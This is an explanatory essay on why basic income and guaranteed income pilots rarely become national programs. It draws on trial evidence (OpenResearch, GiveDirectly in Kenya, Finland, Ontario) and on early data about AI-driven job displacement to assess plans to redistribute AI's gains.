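# Why social policy pilots seldom become national programs, and what that means for AI transition plans

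## The pilots, the national programs and the AI plans that rely on them

A basic income is a regular cash payment that people receive without having to work for it or prove that they need it. Since the late 1960s, governments and charities have run well over a hundred trials of basic income and similar payments, and almost none has become a national program. The idea has meanwhile gained supporters in the AI industry. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said the obvious conclusion is that governments will have to give people money if billions cannot find new kinds of work. Elon Musk expects some form of universal basic income to become necessary. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have also published proposals for protecting incomes. Many such plans assume that governments will redistribute the gains from AI if it displaces a large share of workers.

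That assumption contains four steps, and any one of them can fail. Officials and voters must recognize the displacement and not mistake it for an ordinary slump. A legislature must pass a law. The treasury must raise the money while wages, which supply much of its revenue, are shrinking. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions brought in about half of all tax revenue in 2023. Finally, the payments must arrive and continue after the government that started them has left office. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has about a 24% chance.

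Each step needs different evidence. The treatment of workers who lost jobs to imports or robots is the best guide to recognition. Government actions after past trials are a better guide to the chances of a law, and the histories of existing cash programs are a better guide to funding and survival.

### What the terms mean

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, without a means test or a work requirement. In 2016, Swiss voters rejected a UBI proposal whose backers had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it goes to a selected group, usually people on low incomes. Stockton, California, provided one from 2019 to 2021, sending $500 a month to 125 residents of neighborhoods at or below the city's median income.

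Most US pilots called "basic income" are guaranteed incomes, and the term is often used just as loosely elsewhere. Brookings' *Universal basic income pilots*, a commentary from about 2017, defines UBI more strictly than most, as a monthly cash payment from the state that is equal for everyone in the political community and large enough to close the poverty gap. None of the trials then under way in Finland, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States met that definition.

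A negative income tax is a government payment that is largest for people with no income and shrinks as their earnings rise. Suppose the full payment is $12,000 a year and the government withdraws 50 cents of it for each dollar earned. Someone earning $10,000 then receives $7,000 on top of their earnings, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000. The US government tested schemes like this in four experiments between 1968 and 1982.

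A UBI of $12,000, combined with a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings, would leave every person with the same income as that negative income tax. The UBI looks far more expensive in a budget because the state pays everyone and then takes much of the money back. But the negative income tax costs less only while most people earn wages. If wages disappeared for most of the population, nearly everyone would qualify for the full $12,000, and its cost would approach that of the UBI. Estimates from today's labor market therefore understate what a guarantee for low earners would cost in the situation AI transition plans are meant for.

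A conditional cash transfer pays poor families if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school. The best-known case is Mexico's Progresa, which began in 1997 and paid poor rural families if their children attended school and the family kept up visits to a health clinic.

A pilot, or trial, is a time-limited scheme for a limited group, run to learn about a policy or to show that it works. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, chosen by lot so that researchers could compare them with other unemployed people. Adoption is a government's decision to put a tested policy into regular use, at any size. If a city tests a grant for 200 families and then makes it permanent, it has adopted the grant. Scaling means turning a pilot into a lasting program for everyone it is meant to serve, which is much harder. Mexico scaled Progresa, a program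 of payments to families, by extending it from villages to cities, and by the mid-2000s it reached about five million of them.

### Why a trial may stay small

Organizers run trials for different reasons, so a trial that ends on schedule with nothing after it has not necessarily failed. Some organizers want to learn. In Kenya, a charity planned a trial that would use private donations to pay about 6,000 people for more than a decade. The trial will have succeeded if researchers get a clear answer, even if the answer is that the money would do more good elsewhere.

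Brookings lists questions that small trials leave open, including which existing benefits a UBI should replace and how it would affect taxes, prices, firms and the minimum wage. An experiment in Oakland, California, that offered 100 families up to $2,000 a month could show how those families spent the money, but not what happens to rents when everyone in the city has more to spend. Donors designed and paid for the Kenyan trial, so it also bypassed the bargaining between citizens and the state that a national program would have to survive.

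Other organizers run pilots mainly to persuade. Brookings sees this as the chief value of pilots, and points to the televised debates, opinion polls and documentaries that the American ones prompted. Michael Tubbs, who was mayor of Stockton during its trial, later founded a network of mayors who campaign for guaranteed income. The success of such a trial depends on what voters and legislators do years later, and only partly on the households' results.

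Governments can also use a trial to postpone a decision. A minister whose coalition disagrees about basic income can announce a trial, keep both sides content for a while, and leave the choice to whoever is in office when the results come in. Few governments would admit to this, so outsiders have to infer it from the trial's timing and size, and from whether anyone budgeted for a next stage.

Some pilots have no route to adoption. *UBI was already justified* (2026), an essay from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and advocates, describes an "AI Dividend" that two nonprofits run for people who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. It sends 25 to 50 workers $1,000 a month for a year, and the initial $300,000 would cover 25 of them. The organizers hope to grow by persuading profitable AI companies to donate, but BIEN objects that this leaves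 recipients dependent on the goodwill of the companies causing the disruption. No legislature has a role in the plan, so it would remain a charity even if it grew much larger.

### How much displacement there has been

Displacement means workers losing jobs or earnings because machines, software or foreign producers do their work. By late 2026 AI had caused some displacement, but far less than the plans are designed for. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). In August Goldman had described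 the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

The layoff count could be too low because it covers only cuts that companies announced and blamed on AI. It omits vacancies that are never posted and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June, roughly twice the rate of the announced layoffs. The count could also be too high, because companies have an incentive to present ordinary cost-cutting as a response to AI, as BIEN concedes despite having every reason to stress the danger.

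Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas give that suspicion some support. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A thirtyfold fall in five months probably reflects changes in what companies chose to announce at least as much as changes in what their software could do. Andy Challenger of the same firm has also said that companies may be moving money from salaries to AI whether or not AI does the work. A person laid off for that reason has lost the job because of spending on AI, but not necessarily because AI replaced them.

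The strongest sign that AI is affecting employment is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over their tasks, and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore at 89% of its starting level, 19% below the 110% it would have reached had it kept pace. That shortfall was 15% in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%.

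The three economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, argued that the pattern is not an early sign of AI displacement. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer remote work as a rival explanation. Drawing on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries, they point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones in which people began working from home after the pandemic, so a fall in junior hiring could come from either change.

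Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for this, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler supplied, and the gap remained. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the declines cluster in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern one would not expect from remote work alone. AI therefore probably plays some role, but these findings don't establish how large it is.

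Evidence from other countries is no more decisive. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, a study from October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

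Canada's national statistics agency found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found that young people may be having more trouble getting hired but that AI is not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The Bank of Canada, however, reports that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly struggle to find a job.

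In both the American and French studies, the change so far shows up mostly as reduced hiring. This matters for redistribution because a graduate who never gets a first job appears in no layoff announcement, and most unemployment insurance systems pay only people who have already worked. If displacement continues in this form, governments could take a long time to recognize it, and researchers may still be arguing about the cause when they do.

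### What people expect to happen

People hold three views on how redistribution would come about. Supporters of pilots expect each trial to add evidence and allies until a national program becomes politically possible. Others expect mass unemployment to force redistribution, because governments would have no other way to keep order and keep people fed. A third group, which includes BIEN, holds that workers must secure guarantees early, while they still have bargaining power because employers need their labor.

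Many economists doubt the premise that these expectations share. They think displacement will be modest, and that help into new work will matter more than a permanent income. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls the net effect on jobs uncertain and recommends that the state support affected workers as they change occupations. BIEN replies that AI is becoming able to do more skilled work at the same time as people retrain for it. Which side is right depends largely on whether enough occupations will remain for displaced workers to move into, and nobody can determine that from 2026 data.

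Even a "modest" effect could involve a great many people. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs expects most of the disruption to come in recessions, because that is when companies have automated in the past. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk or machine operator held steady in good years and dropped in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. A recession would make the job losses obvious, but governments could attribute them to the downturn and respond with temporary relief, as they have in past recessions.

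## What cash experiments measure and what they leave out

Much of what researchers know about unconditional cash comes from randomized controlled trials, in which they assign people by lot to receive the money or not and then compare the two groups. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts at least 122 guaranteed income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025. The pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, but only 30 were randomized trials with published results on employment. One of the largest and best documented trials took place in Texas and Illinois.

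### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenResearch designed the study, which cost $60 million. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman contributed $14 million of his own money and that OpenAI added $10 million.

The participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived in 19 counties in and around the Dallas and Chicago areas, and had household incomes below three times the federal poverty level. Their households had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 monthly payment raised household income by roughly 40%. People in the control group of a cash trial often lose interest and stop answering surveys, which can spoil the comparison. The organizers therefore enrolled everyone at $50 a month and drew lots for the $1,000 only months later, after seeing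 who tended to drop out. After two and a half years of payments, 96% of participants still answered the main survey. The researchers also checked participants' answers against state payroll records and time diaries kept on their phones.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, which averaged 30 hours. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower, or roughly 5%. Their partners cut back by about as much, so for each dollar paid, the household earned about 28 cents less. Most of the freed time went to leisure.

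Supporters of cash payments had hoped that $1,000 a month would let people hold out for a better job, finish a degree or start a business. Recipients did stay out of work longer between jobs, by 0.8 months on top of an average of 7.8, but the jobs they found were no better. The researchers collected 35 measures of job quality and could rule out an average gain in hourly pay of more than 58 cents. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. There was no significant effect on education, though people in their twenties may have studied a little more.

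Recipients did not leave the workforce in large numbers. Employment rose in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic, from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Without a control group, OpenResearch could have attributed the 14-point rise among recipients to the $1,000 monthly payments.

Some of the evidence that advocates cite has this weakness. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, concluded in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. It reviewed more than 40 US pilots and based this conclusion in part on substantial increases in full-time work in nearly 60% of the relevant programs. But the review mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Still, the results of randomized trials do not all match OpenResearch's.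 Across the 30 trials that the American Enterprise Institute paper examines, cash raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

The size of the payment probably explains part of the disagreement. A program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months and had no significant effect on work. Another paid new mothers in four US cities $333 a month for six years, and its evaluators found no effect on the mothers' employment. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist who once co-chaired BIEN, writes in *Problems with Pilot Projects* that people far below the poverty line tend to work more when they receive a small grant, while people with full-time jobs tend to work less when they receive one large enough to live on. Advocates and opponents can therefore each cite real trials, and a generous national payment would probably produce results closer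 to OpenResearch's than to Chelsea's.

Recipients spent most of the money. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that recipient households spent at least $300 a month more than control households, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars. After correcting for the spending that people usually forget to report in surveys, the researchers estimate that between 56 and 74 cents of each dollar transferred went on goods and services. Together with the 28 cents of forgone earnings, this accounts for nearly all of each dollar. Recipients' assets grew modestly, but their debts also grew, and their net worth hardly changed.

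The early gains in well-being faded. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that in the first year recipients reported much less stress than the control group and much less trouble affording food. By the second year there was no difference in mental health, and by the end recipients were no better able to meet their food needs. Recipients used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more, and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Their physical health did not improve in surveys or blood tests, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small gains.

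Life satisfaction followed the same course. Vivalt and colleagues point out that they might have drawn quite different conclusions if they had stopped after a year, as many pilots do. They connect the fading to research on how people get used to a higher income. But the first year also fell during the pandemic, before vaccines were widely available, when cash may have mattered more. Because all the recipients began in the same month, the trial can't separate the effect of getting used to the money from that of better times.

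### Villages in Kenya

GiveDirectly, the charity behind the long-running Kenyan trial, pays every adult in the villages it selects, so its payments are closer to a true UBI than those of any American pilot. Researchers randomly assigned 295 villages, with 14,474 households, to four groups. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes the design. In 44 villages, home to about 5,000 people, each adult receives about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough to cover the most basic needs. Adults in another 80 villages received the same daily amount for two years. Adults in a third group of villages each received a lump sum of about $500, and 100 villages received nothing.

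After two years, people promised 12 years of payments had received the same amount of money as people promised two, and the groups differed only in what they expected to happen next. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that villages with the 12-year promise had more businesses, mostly outside farming, with higher revenues and profits. Residents did not work less overall, though many moved from wage jobs to self-employment. Lump sums had economic effects at least as large, while the two-year payments had noticeably smaller ones.

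The likely reason is that useful investments often require a large sum upfront. A sewing machine or a first stock of goods costs several months of payments, which poor villagers find hard to save or borrow. A lump sum covers the purchase immediately. Someone with ten more years of payments ahead can put this year's money into a shop and rely on next year's for food, while someone whose payments are about to stop has good reason to be more careful. In a setting like this, a short trial understates the economic effects of a lasting program.

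Another Kenyan experiment with GiveDirectly has come closest to measuring how cash grants affect people who receive nothing. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-time grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. They chose at random which villages would get the money. They also chose at random the areas where GiveDirectly paid households in two-thirds of the villages and those where it did so in one-third, so they could compare how neighbors fared when more or less money arrived nearby. The grants equaled more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output.

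Households that received no grant increased their spending by about as much as households that received one. Recipients bought from local shops and tradespeople, who then had more to spend. Each dollar of grants increased the size of the local economy by about $2.50, while prices rose by only about 0.1% on average.

At least for this part of Kenya, this result counters the common fear that cash would push up prices until it was worth little. It doesn't carry over easily to a national program in a rich country. The grants came from donors abroad, so no one in the area had to pay for them. Local businesses could probably also serve more customers without hiring or building much. If a government taxes some residents to pay others, the taxpayers have less to spend, and part of the boost disappears.

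### Taxes, wages and the rest of a national program

Donors funded all of these trials, and OpenResearch's payments were legally gifts, exempt from income tax. A national program would have to raise the money, and higher tax rates would reduce what people gain from an extra hour of work, including many workers who would pay more in new taxes than they received in cash. OpenResearch could measure only how people respond to receiving money. Its 5% reduction in earnings is also a poor guide to how the middle class would respond, because participants who started with higher incomes cut back more than poorer ones.

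A trial of this size has no visible effect on wages either, because a thousand recipients scattered over 19 counties are too few for any employer to notice. If every worker in the country had $1,000 a month to fall back on, some would refuse the worst jobs, and Widerquist expects employers to respond with better pay and conditions. That would draw some people back to work, so the national drop in hours could be smaller than the one in the trial. Critics fear that employers would instead cut pay because workers had another source of income. In *The Devil's in the Caveats*, Widerquist says researchers can only partially or indirectly test whether UBI would help or harm workers. Trials that pay a whole town are only slightly better at measuring these effects, because firms and workers compete across much larger areas.

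The Oakland experiment also could not test how cash payments would affect prices, especially rents. Housing was among the largest spending increases for recipients in Texas and Illinois. The Kenyan finding on prices is little reassurance about rents, because village shops can restock much faster than cities can add housing.

The effect of a permanent promise on behavior is harder to estimate, because a worker who knows that the money will stop in three years may keep a job they would otherwise leave. OpenResearch recipients did search harder for work in the final year, and the employment gap narrowed as the end approached. They also saved almost none of the money, which conflicts with a theory economists sometimes use to extrapolate from temporary to permanent payments. That theory assumes people spread any windfall over the rest of their lives, which implies that a typical 30-year-old in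 the trial would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than someone in the control group.

If Americans treat a monthly payment as money for the month, a three-year trial may be a fairer test of a permanent program than the theory suggests. But the Kenyan villagers clearly looked ahead, perhaps because a few hundred dollars can start a business in rural Kenya and rarely can in Dallas. Lasting programs, such as the local-currency benefit in the Brazilian city of Maricá, can provide better evidence of how people respond to permanent payments than any pilot with an end date.

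Critics also worry that if the state pays everyone regardless of work, people will gradually stop expecting one another to work. OpenResearch found little support for this when it asked participants. Recipients seemed to value work more than the control group did, and to think worse of people who do not work. But their neighbors, relatives and coworkers didn't receive the payments. Norms belong to a whole community and may take a generation to change, so three years of payments to scattered individuals can't show how paying everyone would affect those norms.

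Some proposals would fund a UBI partly by abolishing existing benefits, which could leave a disabled person or a family in subsidized housing worse off. To prevent such losses in the OpenResearch trial, its partners excluded people who received federal disability benefits or lived in subsidized housing, and Illinois passed a law that let participants keep their food stamps, health coverage and other aid. This was the right thing to do for the participants, but it means the trial measured the effects of adding cash to the existing safety net and can't show what would happen if cash replaced it.

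### What a partial test can still settle

Widerquist concludes from limits like these that no experiment can establish whether a country should adopt UBI. The effects that matter most take decades and depend on how millions of people affect one another. Experiments also suffer from the streetlight effect, the tendency to focus on whatever is easiest to measure. Hours worked are easy to count, so they dominated the debate over the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s and still get most of the attention. Whether a child does better for growing up in a city without poverty matters more, but no trial can measure it.

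The focus on hours also hides a moral judgment, because a drop in work looks like a failure only to someone who thinks poor people currently work the right amount. Vivalt and colleagues, who found the drop, note that recipients chose to buy some free time with the money, which suggests that they value it highly. A trial can measure how much free time recipients choose, but voters have to decide whether to pay for it.

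Experiments can still refute specific predictions, including some made by experts. Before publishing, the OpenResearch team asked economists to forecast its results. As a group, they came fairly close on hours and employment but expected higher hourly wages and more education than the trial found. Miller and colleagues report that experts were also too hopeful about health. Their average predictions for self-reported health, use of medical care and exercise fell outside the range that the data allowed. The results are strong evidence against any campaigner's promise that $1,000 a month will make poor adults physically healthier within three years, and against any opponent's claim that most recipients will quit their jobs.

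Widerquist accepts that trials can indicate the direction of an effect, and recommends that researchers combine them with other methods, such as computer models of the whole economy. But the results of such a model depend on its assumptions at least as much as on the trial data, so two teams could start from the same OpenResearch results and reach different conclusions about wages. Trials can therefore narrow the dispute about how recipients behave but do little to settle how the national economy would respond.

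### What it would cost to pay everyone

The OpenResearch trial paid its 1,000 main recipients $36 million over three years, or $12 million a year. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the about 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is 270,000 times the trial's yearly payments and about 60% of what the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025.

This is the gross cost, the total of all payments before the state takes much of the money back in tax. For example, suppose a country has three people, with incomes of 0, 50 and 100. The government pays each of them 10 and covers the cost with a 20% income tax.

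| Income before | Payment | Tax | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 90 | −10 |

The gross cost is 30, but the net cost is only 10, the amount that moves from one person to another. The middle earner pays 10 and gets 10 back.

Supporters of UBI are right that the net figure better measures what taxpayers as a group give up. But the gross figure still matters because it determines the tax rate. The middle earner breaks even but keeps only 80 of each extra 100 they earn, which may affect how much they work. The table assumes that no one changes their behavior. In the trial, recipients' reduced work cost the government only about 4 cents in lost tax for each dollar paid out, but the recipients paid little tax to begin with.

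Job displacement would change these figures. Suppose software takes over the middle person's job. If their income of 50 disappears, the government has to tax the one remaining earner at 30% to keep up the same payments. If the 50 instead goes to the richest person as profit, raising their income to 150, a 20% tax is still enough. In both cases, the net cost doubles to 20 and the displaced worker's income falls from 50 to 10. The tax rate that a UBI requires after mass displacement therefore depends heavily on whether the government can tax the profits that replace wages.

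### Paying people when jobs are scarce

AI transition plans are meant to deal with that fall from 50 to 10, but the trials do not reproduce it. OpenResearch's $12,000 a year came on top of whatever people could earn and equaled about a third of the control group's average income. For someone who had lost a $90,000 office job, it would replace about 13% of their pay. The Kenyan payments cover basic needs and would not replace a full wage either.

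The recipients could also find work. Jobs became easier to get in both states during the American trial, and even Finland's experiment, which paid only unemployed people, ran while employment was growing. When jobs are available, the natural question is how many people will choose to work less. If AI removed a large share of jobs, many people would be out of work, but not by choice, and a recipient who gave up a job would often free it for someone who wanted it. The loss of output that worries critics of cash payments would then be smaller, but the payment would have to replace far more lost income.

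The effect of cash payments on work may depend on the labor market. The payments reduced work more in Texas than in Illinois, and Vivalt and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that employment was growing faster in Texas, so recipients could expect to find another job quickly if they left one. If so, fewer people would quit in a slump. But the team had not planned this comparison in advance, and the two states also differ in living costs and in how much other help they give poor households.

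*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients in the Kenyan trial suffered modestly less from hunger, sickness and depression than people in the comparison villages. Before the pandemic, recipients had started new businesses and were earning more as a result. Those extra earnings disappeared during the pandemic, which coincided with the lean season before harvest.

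## What governments did when basic income trials ended

*Basic income experiments in OECD countries* (Chrisp, Smyth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 trials in Europe, North America and Asia. None had ended with a government introducing a basic income, and most had led to no clear reform of any kind.

The record is somewhat less bleak than that suggests. Only 21 of the 38 trials had finished by November 2021. Another 13 were still running, and four were only proposals. National governments led about one in six, while cities, charities and research groups, which cannot pass national laws, ran most of the others. The researchers also excluded any measure that a government had made permanent, so they left out the youth payment in the South Korean province of Gyeonggi, which began in 2019 and had no end date.

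A summary of the review in The Conversation gives three reasons why the trials did not lead to lasting policies. The first is gaps in the evidence, because many organizers tested too many things at once on too few people. Barcelona's trial split its participants into ten groups, the smallest with four members. The second is short-term thinking. Few organizers knew how they would continue after a successful trial, and many lacked the money or legal powers to do so. The third is politics, because unconditional payments remain controversial, especially among people who work and pay taxes.

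Gaps in the evidence are probably the weakest of these explanations. Chrisp and colleagues rate the American experiments of the 1970s as highly reliable, but Congress did not pass a negative income tax.

In *Basic income trials and the politics of scale*, De Wispelaere, Doussard and Chrisp (2025) share the suspicion that many trials serve to postpone a decision by deferring pressure for a permanent policy, although politicians usually say they want evidence. In their account, coalition partners also keep bargaining over who gets the money in the trial, how much and for how long.

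They also consider immediate adoption too strict a standard, and propose judging trials on process, program and politics. Process means what officials and researchers learn about running such a scheme. Program means gradual policy changes, such as a looser means test or a new benefit with some features of a basic income. Politics means public debate, new supporters and new alliances. Judging trials this way includes effects that a count of adoptions misses, but it makes failure hard to identify, since almost any trial prompts some debate. For people who need an income, changes to programs matter most.

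### Two presidents and the negative income tax

The US government ran its four negative income tax experiments in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. The New Jersey experiment began in August 1968 and enrolled more than 1,300 low-income families. Depending on the group, a family with no earnings received between 50% and 125% of the poverty line, and the payment shrank by 30, 50 or 70 cents for each dollar earned. The Seattle and Denver experiment was the largest, with nearly 5,000 families and payments lasting three to five years.

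Recipients worked less in all four experiments, although Black households in New Jersey and husbands in the rural experiment showed no significant reduction. Politicians argued over reductions of around 5 to 7%, not far from the 4% drop in hours that OpenResearch found half a century later. Wives and single mothers cut back proportionally more than husbands. Children also appeared to attend school more and get better grades.

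Richard Nixon proposed his Family Assistance Plan in August 1969, a year after the New Jersey trial made its first payments. The plan was a kind of negative income tax for families with children, including those with working parents. It would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. Nixon tried to use data from the trial to support it. The House of Representatives passed the plan twice, but it failed in the Senate, where conservatives thought it would discourage work and some liberals thought the payment was far too low.

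Payments in New Jersey ended in September 1972. Congress dropped the plan for good that autumn, before researchers had published their main results, so the experiments can't have caused Congress to drop it. In the same bill, Congress created a guaranteed income for elderly, blind and disabled people, which nobody had tested.

Far more evidence was available by 1977, when Jimmy Carter proposed his welfare reform, the Program for Better Jobs and Income. Officials cited preliminary results from the experiments to argue that cash assistance would not cause a mass withdrawal from work. Opponents cited the same experiments and, according to Chrisp and colleagues, presented any fall in working hours as unacceptable. Most press reports concluded that the scheme had failed because people worked less.

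Support for a guaranteed income weakened further when researchers on the Seattle and Denver experiment reported that couples offered the payments broke up considerably more often than couples in the control group. One proposed explanation was that the payments made it easier for wives to leave unhappy marriages. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator who had helped design Nixon's plan and written a controversial report on instability in Black families, withdrew his support for a guaranteed income in response. Carter's reform also failed in Congress.

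In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data and concluded that the negative income tax had no effect on the rate of breakups. Members of the original team defended their result, so the question remains open. Chrisp and colleagues record more divorce in the rural experiment as well as in Seattle and Denver, but they mark the statistical significance of both results as unclear. The reanalysis came 12 years after Moynihan changed his mind, too late to affect the vote.

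In De Wispelaere and colleagues' terms, the experiments were a program failure but a process success. They were the first large randomized trials of a social policy, and governments later tested housing, health insurance and criminal justice policies the same way. Their political effect was probably negative, because they gave opponents a statistic to campaign with.

Canada ran a similar experiment, Mincome, from 1974 to 1979. In the small town of Dauphin, Manitoba, any family with a low enough income could take part, so researchers could study a whole community. Conservative governments then took office in Manitoba and Ottawa, and neither was interested in continuing the experiment. The records went into storage. Decades later, a researcher used health data to show that hospital stays had fallen in Dauphin.

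### Finland

Finland had an advantage because its national government ran the trial and could have legislated afterward. Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's Centre Party proposed it, and the national benefits agency, Kela, carried it out on a budget of €20 million. Kela chose 2,000 unemployed people by lot and made participation mandatory, which avoided the common problem that volunteers may differ from everyone else.

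The €560 a month replaced benefits that recipients already received, so most were no richer at first. But they no longer had to look for work to get the money, and they kept all of it if they found a job. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group. They also reported better well-being, more confidence about finding work and more trust in institutions.

Even that small effect on work is hard to interpret. In January 2018, halfway through the trial, the same government introduced the activation model, which cut the benefits of unemployed people who did not do enough work or training. The new rule affected the control group more than the recipients, so the second-year comparison mixes the effect of a basic income with the effect of the stricter rule. The government's decision also suggests that the trial had little influence on policy, since it added conditions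 to benefits while the trial was still testing their removal.

As in the OpenResearch trial, the organizers left out the taxes that a national scheme would need, an omission that Chrisp and colleagues criticize. De Wispelaere and colleagues think such compromises were necessary to finish the trial on schedule but greatly reduced its influence on policy.

Members of parliament became more negative about basic income on Twitter during the trial, although no new evidence had appeared. The Centre Party lost seats in the 2019 election but stayed in government with two parties that supported basic income, the Greens and the Left Alliance. The new coalition had more supporters of basic income than the previous one, but its program left basic income out and promised an experiment with a negative income tax instead.

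### Ontario

Ontario's trial was more generous and much more exposed to politics. The province's Liberal government enrolled about 4,000 people on low incomes, plus a comparison group of 2,000. A single person with no earnings received C$16,989 a year and a couple C$24,027. The province withdrew 50 cents for each dollar earned, so a single person's payment reached zero at earnings of about C$34,000. The trial was supposed to last three years.

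Ontario's Liberals lost the June 2018 election. Doug Ford, the new Conservative premier, had promised during the campaign to keep the basic income trial, but his government announced its cancellation less than two months after the vote. Lisa MacLeod, the minister responsible, said the trial did not help people become "independent contributors to the economy." There were no results to support or refute this claim. Payments ended in March 2019 after 17 months, and the province never published an evaluation.

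University researchers later surveyed former recipients on their own initiative. Many reported better health and less stress, but without the planned comparison group these answers are weak evidence. The cancellation itself had more effect. It set off protests, and some prominent research and anti-poverty organizations began to speak more favorably about basic income. De Wispelaere and colleagues credit the trial with raising public awareness and support, partly because it had been ambitious. They contrast it with Finland's trial, which ran to the end and changed less. The new supporters did not get the payments restored, however, and recipients who had signed leases or enrolled in courses because they were promised three years of payments had to manage without the money.

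### Scotland, Catalonia and the need for permission

Scotland's trial never began. Four local authorities, backed by the Scottish government, spent several years on a feasibility study. Their design would have covered entire communities, which almost no trial in a rich country has done. Its more generous version would have paid working-age adults about £214 a week, and the plan's estimated cost was £186 million. But the UK government controls most of the tax and benefit system in Scotland. If it had kept counting the payments as income, many recipients would have lost other benefits and gained little. The Scottish government needed the UK government's cooperation to go ahead and did not get it.

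Catalonia, a self-governing region of Spain, had more freedom, but its government lacked a secure majority. The government began planning a large trial in 2021, following the one Barcelona had run from 2017 to 2019. In March 2023 the project lost most of its funding during a fight over the regional budget. It continued under a new director with a narrower design, which De Wispelaere and colleagues consider less relevant to basic income.

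The Barcelona trial probably had little influence on Spain's national minimum income, which pays poor households up to €1,015 a month, although Chrisp and colleagues list that law among the policy outcomes. Spain introduced it in 2020, in the middle of the pandemic, and the officials who ran the trial had avoided working with either the Catalan or the Spanish government.

Dutch cities also faced limits on their power, though milder ones. Ten trials tested whether people on social assistance did better without the usual obligation to look for work. Six had permission under the national welfare law, and four operated outside it. Most included one group that was supervised more closely and another that was left alone, so the trials were more about how to run a benefit than about basic income. Few of the effects were statistically significant. Afterward, the cities asked the national government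 for more freedom to experiment and hoped for fewer compulsory rules.

### American cities and the states that stopped them

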